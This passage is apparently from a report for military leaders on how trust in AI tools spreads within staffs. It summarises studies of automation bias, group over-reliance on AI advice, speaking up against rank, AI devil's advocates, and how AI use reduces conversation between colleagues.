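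In the model, repeating a doubt lowers trust a lot because each report counts as new experience, even when the commander has learned nothing since the last one. Real listeners may discount a complaint they have heard before. The last two rows are more plausible. They show a newcomer's trust falling much further than a veteran's, because the newcomer has less experience to weigh against the remark.

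Recovery would also take longer than the table suggests, since few tools are perfect for nine sessions in a row. If this one is right 80% of the time, the captain's trust matched its reliability before the commander spoke, and after twenty more ordinary sessions that trust would have recovered only to 0.74. But distrust that spreads is harmful only when it leaves trust below the AI's actual reliability. If the tool is right 60% of the time, the same remark brings the captain's trust closer to the correct level.

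The arithmetic also suggests one reason distrust might spread more easily than trust. Someone whose trust is already 0.80 has little room to rise. The captain's trust would rise to only 0.82 if the commander reported complete trust in the tool, but would fall to 0.59 if the commander reported none. This happens even when good and bad news have equal weight, so an experiment could find an asymmetry because people started out fairly trusting, rather than because they listen harder to criticism.

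### The test with fifteen pairs

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 30 people in 15 pairs. Over 15 sessions, each person looked for threats in pictures of ten locations, with help from a drone that highlighted anything suspicious. They had three seconds per location. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the drones were randomly assigned in each session.

The two people did not talk, and neither saw how the other's drone had performed. After a session, each rated the drone they had just used. The partner then saw this rating and gave a new one for the same drone. Finally, each rated the partner's ability to judge the drones. A bonus depended on their joint accuracy, so both had a reason to be honest.

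Average trust in the better drone rose from 0.57 to 0.83, while trust in the worse one fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Partners' ratings also moved closer together, from 0.27 apart on each drone to 0.06 apart on the better one and 0.07 on the worse. People from different pairs, who had seen equally reliable drones but not each other's ratings, ended 0.11 apart on the better drone and 0.22 on the worse.

This is good evidence that one partner's ratings influenced the other's. But the design made some agreement likely, because a person rating a drone they had not used that session had just read their partner's rating and had no other new information about the drone. In a staff meeting, people hear several opinions, often with reasons, and nobody asks them to rate the tool right afterwards.

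Using both direct experience and the partner's reports, the model had a typical error of 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse, on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors rose to 0.085 and 0.107 with direct experience alone, and to 0.128 and 0.130 with the partner's reports alone. People in this experiment relied mainly on what they had seen for themselves, but also took their partner's view into account.

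Part of the improvement comes from the full model's flexibility, since it has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, fitted to sixteen ratings, and the version without reports has four. Guo and colleagues partly address this by hiding the last seven ratings and estimating them from the first nine, with errors of 0.052 and 0.077, but they give those results only for the full model. The most important part of the model for a leader is multiplying the partner's reports by trust in the partner (k in the equations). It has the least support, because the comparison removes the reports altogether and so does not show that this is the right way to weight them.

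### Whether a team comes to agree

Guo and colleagues consider two people who take turns with a robot of constant reliability. Each tells the other how much they trust the robot after using it, and their trust in each other stays fixed. Guo and colleagues prove that each person's trust in the robot then approaches a steady value, though the two values need not be equal. This result does not guarantee that the effect of a careless remark wears off or that both people end up with the same accurate view of the robot.

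Two hypothetical captains trust each other at 0.9 and alternate sessions with a tool that is right 90% of the time. One gives successes and failures equal weight, and the other counts failures three times as heavily. If they never shared reports, their trust in the tool would settle at 0.90 and 0.75. If they share them, and each gives the other's reports the invented weight of 5, it settles at about 0.80 and 0.77. Their trust ends up close together mostly because it falls in the captain whose trust had matched the tool's reliability, so agreement in a team is poor evidence that its trust is calibrated.

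Guo and colleagues prove that two people's trust in a robot ends up equal, but only for the case where one person uses the robot and the other just hears about it. A commander who learned about the tool only from one honest captain would be in the listener's position. The proof does not cover a commander who never uses the tool but keeps telling its users that it is bad, because in the proof only the person who has just used the robot reports on it.

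In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (*Human Factors*, 2026), Renata and Lee simulated teams whose members used automation, took turns and talked, with chance affecting events. They found that members' trust did not converge over time, and report that this matches data from human subjects. Small early differences could leave people with different levels of trust in the end. Renata and Lee point out that most earlier research lasted only hours or days, which may be too short to reveal this effect on, for example, a deep-space mission.

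These findings are partly compatible, since each person's trust can settle at a different level, but they give a leader different expectations. The drone pairs exchanged a rating after every session, which no real staff does. People work different shifts, and an officer who saw the tool fail badly in the first week may stop using it and never see it improve. An officer may also lose confidence in a colleague who keeps disagreeing about the tool, which would lower k and weaken the colleague's influence when the two most need to compare what they have seen. This last possibility is a guess, because Guo and colleagues took trust between partners from the participants' ratings and did not model how it changes.

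After several months, a commander should not assume that the staff share a view of the tool. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or displays that show everyone how the automation has performed. They tested neither remedy, but the equations of Guo and colleagues provide a clear rationale for displays, because seeing shared results is closer to direct experience than hearing a colleague's opinion.

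### Leaders' own standards for AI

The closest study of leaders examines their own trust in AI rather than what they tell others about it. In *Should I Rely on You or the AI?*, Chung and Yang (2026) put people in charge of mixed teams of humans and AI agents. Each team member was either high in both ability and integrity or low in one of them. Leaders generally preferred the humans, and their trust in them stayed stable. Their trust in the AI agents fell when either quality was low, and fell more when integrity was low. In their comments, leaders gave humans baseline trust because humans can adapt, and judged the agents mainly on efficiency and obedience.

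A commander may therefore think poorly of a tool partly because they judge it more strictly than they would judge a captain who made the same mistakes. Subordinates who hear only the commander's opinion cannot correct for this. If they also hear about the mistakes, they can compare them with the tool's record, or with how often people make the same mistakes.

Researchers could adapt the confederate experiment to isolate the effect of a leader's remark. The confederate would command the team and, by random assignment, point out a fault in one output, express general distrust of the AI, or make no comment. Researchers would measure team members' private trust in the AI separately from what they say in front of the commander. They would also count under-reliance as well as over-reliance, because otherwise a team that had stopped using a good tool could appear careful.

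### Choosing how to voice a doubt

Until someone runs such an experiment, leaders have to choose their words on indirect evidence. The table shows how indirect it is.

| Choice | Nearest evidence | Tested with leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault one output or the whole system | Model arithmetic with invented weights, and research on trust spilling over between AI agents | No |
| Give reasons or only the verdict | None that compares the two; the drone pairs exchanged bare ratings | No |
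| Speak before or after the staff | Model arithmetic, and the drone pairs' use of each other's ratings | No |
| Speak to the tool's users or to a wider audience | One experiment with peers in linked teams | No |
| Repeat the doubt or say it once | Model arithmetic only | No |

The doubt a leader voices should be as broad as the evidence for it. If one march time is wrong, the commander might say, "This leg is an hour short of what I get from the map. Recalculate it, and see if the other legs have the same problem." The captain will soon know whether the fault is isolated. If the other legs are wrong too, the commander should say that the tool is unreliable for march times, because calling it a single error would encourage over-reliance. Colonel Bell's rule about courses of action expressed a broad doubt of this kind.

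Even a narrow doubt may spread to other tools. Purdue University (2026) summarises research on people who evaluated one AI agent in the presence of another. Responses varied a great deal. Some people judged the two separately, while others let their view of one shift their view of the other in the same direction. This was more common than the opposite effect, in which one agent looks better because the other looks bad. The US Air Force has a related worry that one unreliable element in a drone swarm will lower trust in all the others, which PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* calls the pull-down effect. A commander who faults the drafting tool could add a sentence saying that the complaint does not concern the translation software, though nobody has shown that this works.

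Reasons matter because they let subordinates disagree. The partners in the drone experiment shared only a number, much like a commander who says "I don't trust it" and moves on. A partner could accept or discount the number but could not tell whether it was wrong. A captain who is given the map distance can find that the commander forgot a rest halt and that the AI's figure was right. This also helps the commander, if the captain feels able to report it.

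Speaking order affects what the leader learns. Suppose the commander has had 3 good experiences with the tool and 7 bad ones, while each of three captains has had 8 good and 2 bad. Everyone trusts everyone else at 0.9, and w is still 5. If the commander speaks first and reports trust of 0.3 in the tool, each captain's trust in it drops to 0.65. The commander then hears 0.65 from all three and rises to 0.49. If the captains report first, in private notes so they don't influence one another, the commander hears 0.80 from all three and rises to 0.54. When the commander then reports that figure, the captains drop only to 0.72.

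In the first case, the commander hears a milder version of their own doubt and may mistake it for confirmation. The difference is modest with these numbers, but it would be larger if captains adjusted their answers to please the commander. Speaking last can also waste time. A commander who already knows that a figure is wrong should say so before the staff spend ten minutes building on it, and in an emergency there is no time for a round of opinions. Waiting is most useful when the commander wants a general judgement on whether the tool is good enough for a task, because the captains' experience is then the main evidence.

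Leaders need to consider who hears a doubt as carefully as how they word it. People in the linked-teams experiment were more open to second-hand distrust when it concerned the other team's AI, and a battalion that has only heard about the drafting tool is in a similar position. If the commander tells the plans section about a fault and the section corrects the order, the battalions need to know what changed. They also need to know about the fault if copies of the uncorrected order have gone out or if they use the same tool. In that case, a written note naming the error and the affected outputs is safer than word of mouth, which may turn it into a claim that the commander thinks the AI is useless.

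## Getting subordinates to challenge the AI and the leader

A commander who words doubts carefully will still notice only some of the errors in an AI draft. Someone on the staff has to find the others and point them out, perhaps after the commander has praised the draft. Having more people present helps less with this than one might expect.

### Two-person crews and automation bias

In the late 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. In the study, described in Skitka's report to the agency, *Automation*, 48 students flew a simple simulator alone and 48 two-person student crews flew it together. An automated monitor announced events and recommended responses, but missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told everyone that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

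On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between crews and solo pilots. A reminder on the display to "verify" made no significant difference either. If two people each independently missed 31% of the events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

The way the crews divided the work may be part of the explanation. The co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot who saw a gauge enter the red zone therefore had to tell the pilot for the crew to respond. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports the comparison. A parallel study found that crews of professional pilots also made these errors, but it had no solo pilots to compare them with, so the finding about crew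 size is based on students.

Another experiment in the NASA report suggests that people treat monitoring software itself as a colleague who is keeping watch. Students working alone with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those who felt the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable helps. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer automation bias errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors,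 except among students who were held accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter telling them they are accountable may add little, and the same could be true of staff officers.

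### Groups that follow the AI more than individuals do

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three strangers. Each individual or group read six profiles of criminal defendants and judged whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They also saw the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that several US states have used. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the profiles in the pool from which the six were drawn. Groups discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on an answer.

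| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance (followed it when it was wrong) | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance (rejected it when it was right) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how many correct decisions they made. Groups did better than individuals when the AI was right, but worse by about the same amount when it was wrong. If rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stayed the same with other AIs, groups would do better than individuals whenever the AI was right more than about 54% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, groups would score about 72% and individuals about 61%, though real groups would probably adjust to a better or worse AI. Following an AI more closely can therefore be a good thing. However, discussion did not help these groups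 tell good advice from bad, which should worry a leader.

The chat logs contain a possible explanation. The first message on the screen always gave the AI's prediction, and some groups opened by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Others used it to break ties, with one participant writing, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Every member had already seen the prediction, which may have shaped their opinions, so using it as a tiebreaker could count it twice.

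The groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the AI's advice, and their accuracy differed less between Black and White defendants. Groups whose members judged such cases in different ways relied on the AI less, but they were no more accurate.

Chiang's groups were peers with little expertise and no leader. The quiz teams in the 2026 tournaments, who knew their subject and agreed on an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, rarely adopted a wrong answer from the AIs. A staff that knows the situation and has made its own estimate may therefore resist bad advice better than Chiang's groups did, although neither experiment isolates the effect of knowledge.

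### When everyone is responsible for checking

People often put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in three-person groups thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as people working alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

If one officer reading an order alone finds 70% of its errors, two officers who read it just as carefully and independently would find 91% between them. But if each relies a little on the other and finds only 45%, together they find about 70%, for twice the work. If one of them also reports only half of what they find, because they are junior or unsure, the team learns of roughly 57% of the errors, fewer than one careful reader would have reported.

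Dividing the order between the readers avoids some of this. If the intelligence officer is responsible for the enemy paragraphs and the fire support officer for the fires paragraph, neither can assume the other will catch a mistake. With d at 0.7, they still find 70% of the errors, and each reads only half the text. A third person has to look for conflicts between paragraphs, such as an artillery plan that has a battalion crossing a river an hour before the march table does. When the stakes justify two full readings, neither reader should learn what the other found until both have reported.

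### Speaking up against rank

Finding an error helps only if the person who found it reports it. A captain might notice a doubtful march time just after the commander has called the AI's draft excellent. Speaking up will delay the meeting and may look like correcting the commander, and the captain could be wrong. If the captain stays quiet and the error comes out later, everyone who read the order shares the blame.

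The authority gradient therefore inclines subordinates to stay silent even when the commander would welcome the correction. A leader's endorsement makes speaking up even harder, because the captain must then contradict both the commander and the software. The other officers may take the captain's silence for agreement and become less willing to speak themselves. This account is plausible, but none of the experiments here had a leader endorse an AI's answer before subordinates responded.

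Rank can also help. The National Academies' *Workload Transition*, a report on how crews cope with sudden demands, notes that a military chain of command may improve or impede communication under stress. In a clear hierarchy, the captain knows whom to warn and who must act on the warning. The captain also needs to be confident that giving the warning is part of the job.

Psychological safety is a team's shared confidence that its members can speak up safely. Researchers usually measure it with a seven-item scale that Amy Edmondson published in 1999. Its items cover, for example, whether the team holds mistakes against people, whether members can bring up tough issues and whether it is difficult to ask for help. In a staff that uses AI, all three matter when an officer has to admit sending on a paragraph without reading it properly.

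Psychological safety does not make officers look for errors, so even those who feel entirely safe will have nothing to report if each assumed that another had done the reading.

How a leader treats mistaken objections matters as much as how they treat correct ones. Under the invented losses in the checking rule, where a missed error counts as a loss of 100, a check is worthwhile once the chance of an error passes about 6%. An officer who sees a 20% chance that a march time is wrong should therefore speak up, even though such objections will be mistaken four times out of five. If the commander shows irritation each time, officers will learn to wait until they are almost certain, and the team will lose most of the useful warnings. The commander can thank the officer and still decide not to order a check.

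### What crew resource management offers

Aviation has been training juniors to speak up for longer than any other field. In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. US accident investigators faulted the captain for not responding properly to the crew's remarks about fuel. They also found that the other two crew members had either not grasped how serious the situation was or failed to convey their concern.

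Accidents of this kind led to crew resource management, or CRM, which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA explain that CRM began with cockpit crews and later expanded to cabin crew, ground staff and other industries, most notably medicine. Part of its purpose is to make sure pilots ask for their teammates' opinions.

CRM courses often teach graded challenge, in which a junior starts with a mild question and becomes more direct if the leader does not respond. One version is called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A captain could use it to question an AI-drafted march table.

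| Step | What the captain does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks about the output | "Where does the three-hour figure come from?" |
| Alert | States the contrary evidence | "I get four hours from the map." |
| Challenge | Names the consequence and proposes an action | "At four hours we miss the bridge. I recommend we recalculate before this goes out." |
| Emergency | Tells people to stop | "Stop. Don't send the order." |

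The wording of a graded challenge helps because the captain doesn't have to invent a polite way to contradict a superior, and the commander can recognise how serious the concern is. If a unit has only seconds, the captain should start at the step that fits the danger. Graded challenge can fail when a leader treats the first question as a request for information, answers it and moves on, or when the subordinate never goes beyond that question.

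Shively and colleagues argue for extending CRM to automation. The analogy partly fits, since a crew has to combine the software's output with what people know, but software has no rank and takes no offence. Questioning the AI is socially difficult mainly when a colleague prepared the output or a leader endorsed it, and CRM wording suits those cases. No published experiment appears to have tested whether graded challenge leads people to catch more AI errors. "Verify" reminders failed in Skitka's crews, which suggests that set phrases about checking may achieve little by themselves.

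The closest clinical evidence comes from Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), who observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses in simulations with an AI agent. In the higher-performing teams, getting information from the AI was associated with more speaking up and more new hypotheses about the patient, while getting information from human colleagues was associated with less of both in higher- and lower-performing teams. The AI may have given people facts that made it easier to raise a concern. But the study was observational, so people who were already forming a new hypothesis may have consulted the AI to test it. Speaking up in these teams also included much more than challenging the AI.

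### Appointed challengers

A leader can instead assign someone to play devil's advocate. The role gives that person permission to disagree, but it also gives others a reason to discount the objections. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research in which human devil's advocates lacked authenticity and the role could threaten their acceptance by the group. Several research groups have tried using an AI challenger because it has no career or friendships to risk.

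In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of a challenger built on GPT-3.5, an older language model, with 350 people in 120 groups. Group members first predicted reoffending on their own, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case. The challenger argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's initial view, and it either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout. A control group had no challenger.

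Of the four versions of the challenger, only the one that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy compared with the control. The improvement was small and only just significant (p = 0.047) in one of four comparisons, so it needs replication. None of the versions significantly reduced over-reliance. The improvement came mainly from cases like those in the AI's training data. The researchers had removed Black defendants with few earlier offences from that data. The AI was right about this group only 37.5% of the time, and the challenger did not reliably help. The challenger was given the AI's recommendation but no information about the gap in the training data.

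People in the most accurate condition also gave the lowest ratings of their own performance. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in the control groups. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort. Some challengers repeated themselves or asked about facts that nobody had, and some participants decided to ignore them.

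Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, measured psychological safety directly. They put 905 people into 572 three-member groups for a ten-minute text chat. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents with a supportive or contrarian persona. They did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and participants correctly identified only 30.8% of the AI teammates.

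Including one AI in a group with two humans had large effects for a ten-minute chat. With a contrarian AI, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups, and raters scored the discussion 0.86 lower. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 and had no significant effect on psychological safety.

The contrarian AI nevertheless seemed to help people think in one of the three tasks, an exercise with an expert solution. People ranked salvaged items by their value for surviving after a winter crash, both before and after a discussion. Those who had talked with another human and a contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. There was no such benefit in the ethical or creative tasks. People who had talked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations, so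 the gain may have come from the AIs' knowledge of survival rather than from disagreement.

Gentler wording might not prevent the fall in psychological safety. Yan and colleagues counted words associated with conflict, positive emotion and other aspects of tone, and differences in these counts explained little of the fall. But word counts are a crude measure of how an objection comes across. People in an ordinary workplace would also know that the challenger was an AI, as they did in Chiang's experiment, and might take its objections less personally.

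In both experiments, people could reach better answers while thinking worse of the team. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for strangers who will never meet again, but a staff has to work together for months, and officers who come to dislike the challenges may stop listening to them. Both experiments studied peers, so neither shows how people would react if a commander had ordered the challenge.

If the challenger is human, the leader could reduce the problem of authenticity by assigning a specific check instead of asking for an opposing opinion. An officer who has spent fifteen minutes with the map and the original order can report an actual discrepancy, or report finding none, without pretending to disagree. Rotating the job would also keep the staff from seeing one person as a nuisance. These suggestions follow from the reported weaknesses of devil's advocates, but the experiments did not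 test them.

### A procedure for a meeting

The following procedure is meant for AI outputs important enough to justify a meeting, such as a course of action or a brigade order. A twenty-minute meeting of eight people takes nearly three hours of work, so the procedure makes no sense for a list of unit names that one person can check.

1. Each person privately writes down a judgement, if possible before seeing the AI's answer.
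2. The most junior person speaks first and the others follow in order of rank.
3. A named challenger reports what they checked and what they found.
4. The leader speaks last, then decides or orders a further check.
5. Someone records the main doubts, the decision and the reasons.

Having people write down their judgements privately has the best support. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which requiring people to think independently first reduced over-reliance but also made them like the tool less. That evidence comes from individuals, and Chiang's 2024 experiment cannot show what the step adds to a group discussion because all its groups made private predictions. The step fails if people have already read the AI's draft or write something vague enough to fit any answer. For a march table, the leader should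 ask each person for a number and how sure they are of it.

The reasons for letting juniors speak first are the authority gradient and the risk that a leader's distrust will spread to the staff, but no study here tests the practice with an AI. Juniors who speak first may still guess what the commander wants and say that, or feel exposed when a senior officer contradicts them in public. Reading from their private notes makes it harder for them to change their answers on the spot. Collecting the notes anonymously would protect juniors more but deny them credit for a good catch. *Voice for the Voiceless*, a study of AI support for groups with unequal power, reports this trade-off. It also found that juniors' experiences varied significantly with the role the AI played, while seniors' stayed much the same. A commander who asks only the senior officers how the meeting went may therefore miss problems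 that the juniors had.

As described above, the evidence for naming a challenger is mixed. It slightly improved accuracy in one experiment but had a clear social downside in another. The leader should say in advance which part of the output the challenger will examine and give the challenger access to the sources. Otherwise, the challenger can only repeat general objections, and people soon stop listening.

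Some indirect evidence supports having the leader speak last. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites research in which people sometimes made worse decisions because they anticipated the preferences of someone to whom they were accountable. Waiting hides the leader's view only if the staff do not already know it, so a commander who has already praised the tool to them gains little by speaking last. If opinions remain split, the leader should decide on the evidence or order a check rather than let the AI break the tie.

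None of these experiments tested whether recording reasons helps. The closest evidence is about accountability more generally. Students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. A short record can still show who agreed to check what, so that nobody assumes a colleague has done it. Recording reasons fails when people write to protect themselves. If the record is later used to punish an officer whose objection was wrong, people will object less often and more cautiously.

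The procedure can turn into a ritual in which the challenger raises a safe point about formatting, the commander thanks them, and the order goes out as drafted. A leader can count how often objections in the last twenty meetings led to a check or a change. If none did, the AI may have been right every time, or the staff may have learned which objections cause no trouble. Giving the challenger a draft with a known error would help the leader tell which explanation is right.

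## How AI changes conversation between colleagues

Staff officers catch some errors in AI drafts by talking to each other outside meetings. A captain who is unsure about a march time asks a colleague, who knows that a bridge on the route is closed. If the captain asks an AI system instead, the answer may come sooner, but the colleague doesn't hear the question, so nobody mentions the bridge.

The spread of trust and distrust among colleagues also depends on casual talk, which is partly why *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) recommends that organisations keep up informal communication. A team that talks less has fewer chances to pass on warnings about a tool, whether sound or baseless.

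Findings on whether AI reduces conversation between colleagues differ depending on what researchers measure. They have counted messages and hours, measured how much people respond to one another, and asked workers whether they would go to a colleague for help. None of these studies had a leader question an AI's output. The participants were peers, individuals working alone with an AI, or employees doing their ordinary jobs.

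### When the AI takes part in the conversation

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, an experiment that Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published in July 2026. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, describes its design and disputes how widely it applies. About 80 undergraduates spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat. Seventeen teams had three students, and the other sixteen had two students and an AI, a small Google model playing a fixed character called Clever Lamarr.

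Students in the teams with an AI responded less to one another and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The AI talked more than anyone else, though its messages added the least new information. The more it dominated the chat, the less valued the students felt. These differences appeared early in the session.

The teams also had different numbers of students. A student in a team of three has two other students to answer, while a student in a team of two students and an AI has only one. If that student replied evenly to everyone, half of the replies would go to the AI. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but as Graffius points out, smaller groups still talk differently. A better test would compare two students with an AI to two students without one.

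Graffius, a consultant who promotes his own model of team development, also objects that the AI had a single talkative persona and that the teams were new, with no leader or agreed roles. The experiment did not vary how much the AI talked, so the link between its dominance and students feeling undervalued may run the other way, if students who felt awkward wrote less and left the AI to fill the silence. Given the design, he reasonably concludes that the experiment shows the drawback of a dominant AI persona, not of AI teammates in general. His suggestion that a different AI would plausibly avoid this drawback still needs to be tested.

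The Irvine group has since tested a quieter AI over a longer period. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams as they worked with the same AI teammate in short weekly chats over five weeks. The software kept the AI to about 30% of the turns, close to an equal share in a team of three students and one AI. The AI challenged quick agreement in nine teams, while in the other eight it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out ignored contributions.

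Students adjusted their tone to the AI's role from the first session, using more social words with the supportive version. Their view of how well the team worked together changed more slowly, with the supportive AI's teams starting below the others and ending above them. Students rated the supportive AI less helpful in every session, yet called it a teammate more often. A leader who judged the supportive AI after one session, or only by asking whether people found it useful, might have removed it too soon.

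The study had no all-human teams, so it cannot show whether students talked to one another more or less than they would have without an AI. The measure of collaboration averaged only three questions, and the answers to them were not especially consistent. The researchers also revised both versions of the AI after the first session. This could have improved the supportive version more, which alone would produce some of the reversal. Nixon and colleagues argue that the revision does not bias the comparison because both versions changed at the same time, but that does not mean both improved equally.

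An AI can also take over part of a conversation by doing a chore that people don't mind giving up. In *GroupEnvoy* (2026), small groups held discussions with an AI that spoke on behalf of people outside the group. In two of the three groups, members took less initiative as the AI began consolidating summaries, and one participant described leaving that job to it. Someone who summarises a discussion has to listen to everyone and ask what unclear remarks meant. Colleagues who leave the summary to an AI may stop asking those questions, although three groups are too few to show how often this happens.

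### Asking the AI before a colleague

Consulting AI privately can reduce conversation between colleagues, even when the AI takes no part in their meetings. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 US knowledge workers to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. Each person read ten short scenarios, eight in which they used AI for part of the work and two in which they did not. They then rated how much they would value, seek and use feedback from a named colleague.

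AI use lowered help-seeking by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 1 to 5. This effect is modest, about a third of the typical variation in the pilot ratings after accounting for differences between people and scenarios. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41), followed by proofing (0.26). The drops for looking up information (0.12) and seeking reassurance (0.17) were not statistically significant. People also felt less connected to the colleague, with ratings falling by 0.25 overall.

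The proofing result is the most relevant to a norm of questioning AI outputs. It suggests that people who have had an AI proofread a draft feel less need to show it to anyone else. One participant said they could get what they needed from the AI and fact-check its responses themselves. Checking alone may be enough to catch a misspelt unit name, but a colleague might have noticed something the participant would never have thought to check.

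Willingness to ask for help did not differ significantly between people who used the AI as an assistant and people who handed it the whole task. Chow and colleagues suggest that once workers feel they have enough help, it matters little how they got it. This is plausible given that individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 Procter & Gamble professionals.

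People rated their help-seeking 0.31 higher when colleagues could see their exchange with the AI in a shared workspace than when they used the AI privately. Half of the AI scenarios were shared and half private, so the averages imply that private use lowered help-seeking by about 0.39 compared with no AI, and shared use by about 0.09. Some participants said a colleague who could see the exchange could help without needing the whole problem explained, and that the record showed they had already tried to solve it themselves.

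Participants were reporting what they would do in imagined situations, and the shared scenarios made asking easy because the colleague could already see the problem. In a real office, the colleague would have to read the exchange first, and Chow and colleagues warn that tagging someone into a long conversation with an AI may only move the work from the person asking to the person helping. They also recruited only people who used AI regularly and did not distrust it, so sceptics might behave differently.

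In the study, managers' relationships with colleagues seemed less vulnerable, though this finding is tentative. In the AI scenarios, junior staff scored 0.50 lower than managers on help-seeking, and senior staff who were not managers scored 0.41 lower. But only 21 participants called themselves managers, and none supervised more than one person. The comparison also left out the scenarios without AI, so managers may ask for more help whether or not they use AI. If the difference is real, a leader who still consults colleagues freely might not notice that juniors have stopped doing so.

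Using AI might also make people want more social contact. *No person is an island*, by Pok Man Tang and colleagues, proposes that working with AI deprives people of this contact, and that they respond by either reconnecting with others or withdrawing. The research included four studies, the first with 166 biomedical employees, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. Chow and colleagues report that it linked frequent AI use to loneliness and insomnia, and also to a stronger need for affiliation and more helping of colleagues. These findings are compatible with a fall in help-seeking, since an officer may offer colleagues more help while asking them for less.

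People who raise doubts through software may also get out of practice at raising them in person. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants discussed scenarios in which an AI helped team members support one another. One worried that people who rely on an AI to say what they are uncomfortable saying might train themselves not to ask questions without it. This is one person's prediction, but a captain who has never questioned a superior's figure in person may find it harder to do so in an emergency.

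### What people say to an AI partner

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reported that people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner. All the extra messages went to the AI, so the result is not evidence that AI increases communication between colleagues.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, either with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Participants had 40 minutes and could chat with their partner while both edited the same text and images. The 56% increase corresponds to roughly 35 messages per participant in human-AI teams, compared with 22 in human teams. Each of Ju and Aral's human-AI teams had only one person, so by design, messages to another person fell from about 22 to none.

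In the experiment, the share of messages about the task was 9 percentage points higher with an AI partner than with a human one, and the share of social or emotional messages was 11 points lower. People with human partners apologised for delays and told each other to take their time, while people with AI partners gave more instructions. People with AI partners also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs.

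People have good reason to skip small talk with software, which needs no reassurance. Between two humans, though, social messages were associated with higher output. It would be a problem if officers who spend the day giving instructions to an AI began to address captains the same way. Ju and Aral did not study participants' later conversations with people, so their experiment cannot show whether the habit carries over.

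Suspicion that a colleague is using AI may also affect how people talk. Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was human or an AI. Almost everyone with an AI partner recognised it, but only 57% of those with a human partner said afterwards that they believed the partner was human. The rest were unsure or thought it was an AI. People who recognised a human partner sent nearly five more messages than those who did not. Doubt may have discouraged conversation, or people who talked more may have noticed more signs that their partner was human.

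A synopsis of *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, by Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, reports that AI-suggested replies made messages more positive, but people judged others more negatively if they suspected them of using AI. A friendly note to a colleague may therefore do little good if it looks machine-written. A participant in *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* said that a teammate's support could seem inauthentic to someone who later learned that an AI had prompted it.

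### Six months of email and meetings

Short experiments with strangers cannot show what happens among colleagues who have to keep working together. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI in ordinary workplaces. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave some of 7,137 workers access to Copilot, an AI tool built into their email, documents and video meetings. The trial lasted six months at each firm.

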